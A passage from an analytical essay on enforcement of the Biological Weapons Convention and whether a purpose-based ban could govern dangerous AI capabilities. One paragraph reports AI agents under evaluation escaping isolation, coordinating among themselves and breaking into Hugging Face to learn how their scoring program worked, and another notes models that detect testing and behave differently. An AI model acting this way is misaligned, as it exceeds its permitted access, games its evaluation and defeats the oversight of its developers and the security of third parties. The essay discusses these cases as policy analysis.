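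Western governments learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council, and the two governments also seem to have been reluctant to embarrass a leader whose cooperation they needed on nuclear weapons and German reunification. Soviet officials denied the accusation but let a British and American team visit four institutes in January 1991. They restricted what the team could see, and the team left more suspicious than before. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

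President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, and he ordered its end. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, first civilian and then military. Teams visited former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the other two countries, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The talks gradually stopped by about 1996 after the governments failed to agree on rules for visiting military sites, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main army laboratories.

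The visits were based on equal access, which seemed fair but gave Russia an easy way to delay them. Whenever the Americans or British asked to see an army laboratory, Russia could ask in return to see something they did not want to show.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. It made its biological weapons between those dates, when Article I did not yet bind it. As a signatory, it had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty is weaker and vaguer than Article I's ban. The Geneva Protocol, which Iraq had joined in 1931, let it possess the weapons but not use them first.

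Iraq later said it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax bacteria and toxins. UN inspectors exposed the programme through its purchases of growth medium, and in 1996 they supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main production plant.

### Cuba's complaint

On 21 October 1996 an American anti-narcotics plane crossed Cuba on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. About two months later, Cuban officials found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Cuba believed the plane had released the insects. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make his plane visible to a nearby Cuban airliner.

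Cuba formally accused the United States in April 1997. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), Cuba was not satisfied with the American explanation, so at the end of June it asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a meeting. Zanders and Hart note in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that no state had started this procedure since the treaty took effect in 1975.

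The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Seventy-five parties and three signatories attended, according to *Cuba BW allegations*. Soutar said afterwards that the flight and the infestation had both happened but that the meeting could not establish that the flight had caused the infestation, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that stage. They asked diplomats from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia to help clarify the matter by the end of the year. In December Soutar reported that the technical complexity of the case and the passage of time had prevented a definite conclusion.

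That was a reasonable result on the evidence, but it satisfied nobody. An early field survey might have shown whether the infestation began under the flight path or had arrived earlier by another route, such as imported plants, but by August the insects had been spreading for at least eight months.

### Russia's complaints

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused it of developing biological weapons in US-funded laboratories. Ukraine and the United States denied this. For years, the American programme had paid to secure dangerous pathogens left over from Soviet times and to improve disease detection, and the State Department had described it publicly in April 2020, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine (The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council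 bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*).

Russia asked for a consultative meeting under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history. At the September meeting, the United States and Ukraine responded, but the parties could not agree on whether the accusations had merit (Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022)). In October, Russia became the first state to file a complaint under Article VI. Lederer (2022) of the Associated Press describes a 310-page document and a draft resolution under which all 15 Security Council members would form a commission to investigate.

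Russia based its case on contracts, Pentagon funding for the laboratories' work, and lists of the pathogens they held. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, and a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish drone maker about spraying equipment. The patent and the letter prove very little, because a patent shows only that an inventor described an idea, and farmers commonly use drones to spray crops.

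On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if the three countries that opposed it had no veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the reasons members gave. Norway had read the annexed documents and found mainly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer, before any investigation. Mexico doubted that a commission could report in 28 days, as the draft required. The United Arab Emirates thought members should first agree on when and how to use Article VI. China argued that some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered in September and that a fair investigation could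 settle them.

China's argument has some force in general, since an innocent state can't clear its name if others refuse to investigate. But this commission would not have been a good way to investigate. Its members would have included Russia, which made the accusation, and one of the two accused states, and Russia was at war with the other. India and Brazil drew the more useful conclusion that the treaty needs a binding verification system.

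The accusation returned on 12 June 2026, when the departing US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL, *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). A week later the Russian general Alexey Rtishchev called them further evidence that Ukraine had violated the ban, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine*, 2026). Reason countered that the laboratories were never secret and that the Pentagon had published a fact sheet about them in March 2022 (*Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine*, 2026).

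Rtishchev's main argument applies the treaty's own test. He said that an institute in Kharkiv held the agents of cholera, tularaemia and brucellosis, while Ukraine's actual health problems were rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis. But public health laboratories keep samples of rare and dangerous diseases so they can recognise them, and tularaemia and brucellosis do occur in Ukraine. His claim that the stocks were "large" is weaker because he gave no amounts that a neutral expert could check against the institute's work. American funding does not show what the work was for.

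Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has since complained that Washington and Kyiv still have not answered Russia's questions about biolabs (Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*).

### What the United States alleges

The United States publishes its own assessment of whether other countries are complying with the ban every year. The U.S. State Department's report (2025), which covers 2024, names four parties to the BWC, all of which deny having biological weapons.

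| State | American finding | Reasons given | What the state has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of Articles I and II | It absorbed the Soviet programme and is renovating a former Soviet weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence work |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of Articles I and II | It can produce and genetically modify agents | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no reports since |
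| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research; concerns about compliance with Article I | Military-linked institutes do dual-use research, including on toxins | No biodefence programme, only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Concerns about compliance with Article I, and not enough information about Article II | Military toxin research, and no evidence that it dismantled an earlier programme | Yearly reports since 1989 that mention no offensive programme |

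The report assesses compliance from one government's point of view, and most of the intelligence behind it is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence. American accusations also have a mixed record. The United States was right to doubt the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, never proved its case about yellow rain, and was wrong about Iraqi stockpiles in 2003.

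The Russian finding is the most plausible of the four, because Moscow had a huge programme, lied about it and never let outsiders check that the army's part had ended. But the published evidence is mostly about capability and secrecy. For example, the renovation of an old weapons institute, which in the report's words "could support" an offensive programme, is also consistent with a defensive one.

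The Iranian finding is much less certain. The State Department acknowledges that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted research and drug production from banned work, and it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. The same difficulty in judging purpose arose in 2001 over American biodefence projects.

### What went wrong in each case?

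An accusation can produce no result because the parties disagree about what the treaty forbids, because nobody can establish the facts, or because nobody is willing or able to act on them.

| Case | Was the meaning of the ban in doubt? | Could outsiders establish the facts? | What were the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | No | Only after many years, with help from defectors and surviving medical evidence | Private pressure and a few visits, but no formal penalty |
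| Iraqi programme | No, but Article I did not bind Iraq until 1991 | Mostly, after four years of imposed inspections | Inspectors had the main plant destroyed, and sanctions continued |
| Cuba's complaint | Partly, because some parties thought the treaty did not cover insects | No | None |
| Russia's complaints | No, since a weapons laboratory would be illegal on any reading | The parties reached no consensus, and the Council found too little evidence to investigate | None for the accused, and none for making a poorly supported charge |
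| American findings on Russia and North Korea | No | Not independently | American sanctions on Russian organisations, and continued monitoring of North Korea |
| American findings on Iran and China | Partly, where military research might be defensive | No | Continued monitoring |

Vague wording had little to do with the worst violation, the Soviet weapons program. Soviet officials described their institutes as medical or defensive, but they did not argue that the treaty allowed a state to fill weapons with anthrax. A list of banned pathogens would not have stopped them, because their weapons used anthrax, plague and smallpox, which any list would have included.

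The general purpose criterion made it harder to establish whether a state had broken the ban, because outsiders had to disprove a cover story as well as find the germs. But a list of banned pathogens would have made this nearly as hard, since it would also have needed an exception for medical research.

Better evidence would not always have been enough. By 1990 the British and American governments had a well-placed witness but chose to handle the matter quietly. Iraq was treated much more harshly because it had just lost a war and had no veto. The treaty has no scale of penalties, so what happens to a violator depends on how powerful it is and what else other governments want from it.

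Cuba's complaint is the only formal one in which the ban's scope was seriously in doubt, and even in that case the lack of evidence mattered more. The parties never had to decide whether dropping insects would break the treaty, because investigators did not show that the plane had dropped any.

### Has the norm held anyway?

Many specialists argue that the ban has worked better than its enforcement record suggests, because it has made biological weapons shameful. No government openly claims to have them or to have a right to them. Accused states deny the facts instead of defending the weapons, and Russia used the treaty's procedures to accuse its opponents. PRIF describes biological attacks as very rare, and there has been no confirmed large-scale attack by a state since the treaty took effect.

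The norm against openly possessing biological weapons seems strong. It limited what the Soviet Union could do with its arsenal, since a government cannot easily deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. But it did not stop the Soviet leadership from building that arsenal.

The ban also failed to stop smaller programmes, which a count of large attacks would miss. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s called Project Coast, whose scientists prepared poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. In 1978 an assassin in London murdered the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, almost certainly with ricin. The Bulgarian secret service was suspected of killing him with Soviet help, and both countries were parties to the treaty.

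The rarity of attacks is weak evidence that the norm restrains governments. They may refrain because they doubt the weapons' military value, as Nixon's advisers did, or because they fear infecting their own troops or provoking a state with nuclear weapons. An attack that looked like a natural outbreak might also never have been counted.

Government archives could provide better evidence. If records showed that a state had the skill to make biological weapons and a military use for them, but chose not to build them because of the treaty or the likely disgrace, that would be evidence that the norm influenced its decision. Records in which officials discussed only cost and military usefulness would suggest the opposite. Historians would need such records from many countries, including ones that never came under suspicion, and few governments have made them public.

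If a state were proven to have carried out a biological attack, and its allies condemned it and accepted sanctions that hurt their own interests, that would also be strong evidence that governments take the ban seriously. The precedent under the chemical weapons treaty is discouraging, because Syria used chlorine repeatedly and its allies kept protecting it after investigators had blamed its air force.

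## What would a purpose-based ban on AI capabilities say?

An AI rule modelled on Article I of the BWC would forbid anyone from building or keeping a system with a dangerous capability unless a peaceful purpose justified it. No treaty contains such a rule, but parts of it appear in European law, company policies and academic proposals.

### Article I, term by term

| Words in Article I | Nearest counterpart in AI | Match |
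|---|---|---|
| "never in any circumstances" | A ban with no exception for war or national security | Good as wording, though hard to sell to governments that rely on AI for defence |
| "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Train, copy, store, buy or keep a model | Good |
| "agents, or toxins" | A model, with its tools and safeguards | Weak, because the same model can go into many systems |
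| "whatever their origin or method of production" | Whatever the design, data or amount of computation | Good |
| "types" | Capabilities | Weak, because tests reveal them only partly |
| "quantities" | Scale of deployment, or breadth of access | Almost absent for scale, weak for access |
| "justification" for peaceful purposes | Permitted use | Good for specialised models, weak for general ones |
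| Weapons and equipment "designed" for hostile use | Software built for an attack | Weak, because defenders use such software too |

A model is harder to define than a microbe. It can do much more when its developer connects it to the internet and lets it run programs than when it only answers questions in a chat window. A rule would therefore have to cover the whole system of model, tools and safeguards. But anyone who obtains the weights can build a different system around them, so the rule would also have to cover the weights.

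An AI capability is only a rough substitute for a type of biological agent, because it is harder to test for. A laboratory can identify a strain of anthrax with a standard test and expect the same result if it repeats the test. A test can show that an AI model can do something, but a failed test proves less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to how developers train general-purpose models. Evaluators of a hiring tool know what to measure and can repeat one another's results, because the tool has a defined task. A model that learns by predicting missing words has no such task, and the questions in standard tests are often very different from the work people give it.

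The quantity test is the hardest to apply to AI. A large stock of bacteria is evidence of purpose, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model from one set of weights, and copying those weights costs almost nothing. Large scale may even suggest innocence, since a model with a hundred million users is probably a commercial product, while one that a ministry keeps on an isolated cluster could have any purpose. The closest equivalent to an oversized stockpile might be the unexplained use of a large amount of computing power to run a model that is good at hacking.

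Breadth of access is a more useful substitute, because a regulator can ask why the public needs a capability that could be restricted to a few vetted specialists. For example, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers in September 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

The requirement of a peaceful justification applies well to specialised AI systems. A company that trains a model on protein structures can explain the model's purpose, and an outsider can compare that explanation with the company's data and customers. "Protective" purposes would presumably include testing models for dangerous abilities. This would raise the same dispute as biodefence, because a team that builds an attacking program to test its own defences has still built an attacking program.

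Article I's paragraph on delivery equipment has no exception for peaceful purposes, which would cause more trouble in computing than in biology. Security companies use attack software every day to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. An AI version of the paragraph would ban these tools unless it included an exception, and adding one would weaken the clearest prohibition in Article I.

### What triggers existing AI rules

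Existing rules depend on a system's purpose, on what it can do, or on what went into making it.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Purpose, and sometimes effect | Nobody may market or use a system for the listed practices |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Capability | The company adds safeguards and restricts access |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels | Capability | The company adds safeguards |
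| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Computation for who has duties, capability and harm for what they must assess | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer must assess and reduce the risks |
| American executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

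Article 5 of the EU AI Act is probably the closest existing law to a purpose-based ban on AI. It prohibits, for example, systems that use manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it meant well. Article 5 also prohibits supplying a system for the "specific purpose" of predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime.

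Article 5 reverses the structure of Article I, however, because it bans only the practices it lists. Such a list can go out of date just as a list of pathogens can. In July 2026 the EU added to the list systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, after such systems had come into widespread use. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

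These additions matter here because they cover general-purpose systems. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not market a system intended to generate such material. It also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material, unless the company has put reasonable safeguards in place. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose, so accidental output is not a violation. The preamble adds that companies may still develop the technical capability, whereas Article I of the BWC bans development.

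The AI Act also has exceptions that the BWC lacks. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, apply to the prohibited practices. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what its provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Officials can check these documents, but a dishonest provider can write innocent-sounding instructions, so the rules on effects and foreseeable output are also needed.

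**Capability.** AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, so the threshold sets a condition on release and does not ban anything.

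Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The company said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Neither level depends on why anyone built the model, so they are more like the functional rules for pathogen research than like Article I.

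California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines catastrophic risk by both harm and capability. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it uses an input to determine which companies are covered and capabilities to define the risks they should look for.

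An input threshold usually counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The American order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests that its drafters doubted that one threshold could suit every danger.

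Proposals for international agreements show how hard it is to choose a limit on training computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training a model with more than a set amount of computation, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a risk but does not prohibit the model.

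### Gupta and Reddie's definition

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy focused on computation because officials never specified what they wanted to prevent. They propose defining "AI weaponization" as either the intentional use of an AI system to produce certain effects or a system's "objective immediate capability" to produce them. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and material help in achieving either.

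The definition of weaponized AI includes capability because intent is hard to prove, and by the time it is proven, it would be too late to prevent harm. A system that can design new pathogens would count as weaponized whatever its developer intended. The word "immediate" limits the definition to harmful abilities that already exist or can be achieved with few resources, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify.

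Gupta and Reddie's definition is very different from Article I because either intent or capability is enough to meet it. Under this definition, no purpose can justify an immediate dangerous capability, so a vaccine laboratory's model might count as weaponized. They want to leave room for legitimate dual-use research, but the definition protects it only when the harmful use is still some way off, which would give the most capable research tools the least protection.

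"Asymmetric advantage" is also too broad for a ban. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that it could cover logistics and intelligence analysis, which every army does lawfully. They defend their approach by noting that the law of armed conflict judges weapons by their effects. But that law permits most weapons and restricts how armies use them, while the BWC bans a whole category. The definition is better suited to deciding which systems governments should test, which is closer to how Gupta and Reddie would use it.

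They oppose computation thresholds partly because small models can be dangerous. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on modest hardware. A model trained on Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset, could pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. These examples show that computation is a poor measure of military usefulness, but they are little evidence about mass-casualty weapons, and there is no sign that most governments want to ban target recognition. The drug-discovery software that generated molecules as toxic as VX supports their argument better.

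Gupta and Reddie also argue that a rule about computation is politically fragile. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie think withdrawing it was easy because the policy had never defined weaponization, so nobody had to show that the danger had fallen. With a clear definition, officials would at least have had to address whether it had, although a new administration can abandon a well-defined rule too.

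Thresholds based on training computation also have technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while the legal thresholds have stayed fixed. At that rate, leading models use ten times as much computation after about 20 months. Regulators also rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing regime counts training computation and none attaches duties to inference (running the finished model). A developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computation for inference.

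There is still a good case for computation thresholds. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Training a very large model takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a small experiment. Larger training runs have tended to produce more broadly capable models. A threshold also spares most universities and small companies from expensive tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-funded developers in the world, singled out models of their own for cyber and weapons risks, which is roughly what supporters of thresholds would expect.

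Much of the disagreement goes away if the threshold only decides who must test their models. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses tonnages this way, to select plants for inspection rather than to define a weapon. Gupta and Reddie accept something similar, proposing that systems be tested continuously for whether they can carry out dangerous tasks and that officials adjust the computation thresholds in response to the results. This seems right, provided governments can also demand tests of specialised models far below the threshold.

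### A draft clause and four tests

The following clause is the author's own illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> 1. No one may develop, acquire, keep, release or run an AI system with a dangerous capability, however that capability was produced, unless a peaceful purpose justifies the capability, the scale of its use and others' access to it.
>
> 2. A capability is dangerous if it would materially help someone to kill many people or disable essential services, immediately or after minor modification.
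>
> 3. Anyone who releases or runs a system with a dangerous capability must take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable harm, including harm that no one intended.

Paragraph 1 follows Article I. Paragraph 2 uses Gupta and Reddie's idea of immediate capability but leaves out asymmetric advantage. Paragraph 3 adapts the EU's rule on safeguards.

**A vaccine-design model.** Suppose a laboratory trains a model to predict how a virus might change, so that the laboratory's next vaccine will still work. If the predictions could also help someone make the virus more dangerous, paragraph 2 applies. The laboratory can justify the model much as a vaccine plant justifies its cultures, by showing that the work requires this ability and that only the people doing the work have access. The laboratory would break the rule if it trained the model to do dangerous things that vaccine design does not require,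 or put the model on a public website without a good reason. The biological test works well here because the model has one main purpose.

A company whose general assistant could help a weapon-maker can point to millions of students, programmers and doctors who use it peacefully. These users don't need help with weapons, but the knowledge that would help a weapon-maker overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry, and the company may be unable to remove one without damaging the other. Paragraph 1 would therefore allow almost any assistant. The company's main duties would come from paragraph 3, which would require it to make the assistant refuse dangerous requests, to watch for misuse and to restrict the riskiest functions. A person who asked the assistant for help with a weapon would violate paragraph 1, because his purpose in running the system would not be peaceful.

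Paragraph 1 would still apply to a version without safeguards. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned such a version, and the general public has no obvious peaceful need for one. A government laboratory that tests models for weapons risks does need one, so the same weights could be lawful in the laboratory but unlawful on a public website.

**An openly released model.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. The developer could cite peaceful reasons for publishing, such as independent research, privacy and use in countries that cannot afford commercial services. These reasons are strong for most models. For a model with a dangerous capability, the developer would have to explain why everyone needs access, and that would be difficult if vetted researchers could get most of the benefit through a controlled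 service. Safeguards that users can easily remove would not help the developer's case, because paragraph 2 counts what the model can do "after minor modification".

The harder problem is timing, because someone may discover a dangerous ability a year after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the copies. It would be unfair to punish a developer for something nobody could have known, so a court should ask what reasonable testing would have shown on the day of release. The EU's preamble similarly calls for judging a provider's corrective measures in light of how the provider distributed the system, including open releases. A standard based on reasonable testing would protect careful developers, but it would sometimes fail to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

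In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. No person had ordered the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

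A direct copy of Article I would probably not cover this attack. OpenAI was measuring a risk, which is a protective purpose, and the agent's own aim does not count because the law places duties on people, companies and states. The BWC has the same gap for accidents in peaceful laboratories. Paragraph 3 of the draft would cover the attack if a reasonable developer would have foreseen an escape and contained the agents better, which is a test of negligence rather than purpose.

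Even then, the draft applies only if the agents could have helped to kill many people or disable essential services. It would not cover a less capable system that broke into a company. California's definition fits the event better in one respect, since it mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and systems that evade control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

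### Does the argument for transfer hold?

The argument for applying the BWC's approach to AI goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list in advance the AI systems that will be dangerous.
2. The same system can serve peaceful and hostile ends, so banning systems by name or size would stop useful work and miss some threats.
3. Article I deals with both problems in biology by making legality depend on a peaceful justification.
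4. The things that Article I requires people to justify have close enough counterparts in AI.
5. A purpose-based ban could therefore govern AI capabilities.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that before the First World War states had banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because soldiers released the gas from canisters. A later ban on blinding lasers avoided this kind of loophole by covering lasers designed to blind, whatever their power. They consider that ban successful so far.

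The second premise is true, but AI differs from biology even more than that, because one general model serves every purpose at once. Wang and colleagues give the examples of children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with its own risks. They argue that rules for the model itself end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", so they would regulate uses and effects instead. Applying a purpose test to each use works for punishing a user who wants a weapon, but it does less to prevent the harm. Whoever holds a biological agent usually decides what it is for, whereas an AI developer holds a model that millions of strangers decide how to use.

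The third premise holds only if people know what they have to justify. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, and users may find more once they add tools or use more computation for inference. Biologists have a milder version of this problem, as the mousepox experiment showed. Borrowing the word "retain" from Article I would partly solve it, since a developer who discovered a dangerous ability would have to justify keeping it. Developers would need to test their models repeatedly, and the rule would not help once the weights were public.

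Some people also reject the third premise because they think certain systems would be too dangerous for any purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid states from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "by any means". The wording is technology-neutral but has no exception for peaceful work, so a laboratory developing superintelligence to cure diseases would still break it. If the main danger is losing control of a system, this approach makes more sense than a purpose test, because good intentions would not make the system safer. The American ban on funding mirror organisms rests on similar reasoning.

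The fourth premise is the weakest. In biology, quantity is evidence of purpose, but it is much weaker evidence for AI models because they are so easy to copy. The difference is one of degree, since bacteria also multiply easily and Article I has remained workable without fixed limits. But growing and storing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage.

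"AI weapon" is also hard to define. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to asking nineteenth-century states to give up industrialisation. The BWC does not define a biological agent, but its negotiators shared a rough idea of germ warfare, whereas "AI weapon" could mean targeting software, malware, propaganda or a chatbot that helps a poisoner. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cite research suggesting that bans work better when they are narrow and clearly define what they permit. A drafter can avoid the term by naming serious harms, as the illustrative clause does, though courts would still have to decide what counts as "material" help. Listing every harm an AI system could cause would recreate the problem in Bond v. United States.

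A purpose-based ban is suited only to dealing with people who set out to use AI for mass harm, and with specialised systems whose makers can state their purpose. It would permit nearly everything for general models unless a second rule required safeguards. That rule should depend on what a model can do, and the amount of computation used should help decide which developers have to test first.

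## Could an AI agreement be enforced better than the Biological Weapons Convention?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit into a small building. Inspectors could therefore check the largest AI projects more easily than they could check for biological weapons. They would have much more trouble determining what a finished model can do, or finding a small model trained for a harmful purpose. The governments that would have to admit inspectors also value AI far more than Nixon's advisers valued biological weapons.

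### Lessons from five security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with four other arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals; the OPCW; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

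Their main lesson is that an agreement needs verification, and they blame the BWC's lack of it for the failure to detect the Soviet programme. That is fair, but their account of Iran shows that inspectors also need outside help. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the breach afterwards. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would similarly depend on intelligence agencies and on engineers willing to report their employers.

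Wasil and colleagues also warn that inspections can expose commercial and state secrets, which was one American objection to the BWC protocol. This problem is worse for AI because someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, whereas an inspector who learns how a company grows a vaccine culture would still need a factory to profit from it. Inspectors could avoid handling the weights by measuring a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic, but this would reveal less about what the chips are computing.

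A third lesson is that agreements must keep up with technology. Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to block updates to the arrangement's control lists, and the BWC's parties have not agreed on an interpretation of Article I since 2016. An AI agreement would need a faster way to update its rules. The OPCW's Executive Council takes most decisions by a two-thirds majority and reserves some seats for countries with large chemical industries. A similar council for AI could guarantee seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto, though both might refuse to join on those terms.

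The IAEA and the OPCW also reward members with help in using nuclear energy and chemistry peacefully. An AI body could offer access to models or computing power. This would appeal mainly to countries without leading AI companies, which are the countries whose restraint matters least. The United States and China would supply most of the benefits, so they would need another reason to join.

None of these bodies can do much to punish a powerful state. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The two leading AI powers both have vetoes there, so the Council could not act against either. A bilateral treaty would avoid the Council but could collapse over an unrelated dispute. Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

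### What inspectors could count

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start at the factories. They could record each chip's serial number, track the chip to a data centre, and compare the number made with the number that governments declare. This accounting works better for chips than for bacteria, which reproduce. Its main weakness is the starting count, because companies have already sold very large numbers of chips and nobody has a complete record of where they are.

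Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. An operator could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun part of it on their own machines to see whether the results matched. They could also watch the traffic between chips, because a large training run requires many chips to exchange data quickly for weeks or months. But the same chips can train models and run finished ones, and a dishonest operator would try to make one activity look like the other.

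Some of the enforcement could be built into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that stop working after a set number of operations or need a new licence to continue. They acknowledge that some of their proposed mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

### What inspectors would have to test

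The main difficulty is that the things inspectors can count most easily are not what makes AI dangerous. A large data centre may be doing harmless work, and a small model trained on the right data could help someone make a weapon. Gupta and Reddie add that limits on chips do not reliably stop developers from building capable models, since Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls.

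Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that computation is an indirect measure of risk, but they still prefer it as a trigger, partly because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Both criticisms are right, so an agreement would probably need both measures.

Capability tests would be harder to use between rival governments than inside one company. A government could submit a weaker version of a model and keep the stronger one. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and check that the data centre was running the same weights, but this would require access that developers fear giving. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

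The tests can be sensitive too. A detailed test of weapons knowledge shows which problems experts consider important, much as listing the Novichok agents would have revealed what Western intelligence knew. If inspectors kept the questions secret, an accused government could say it had no way to check the result.

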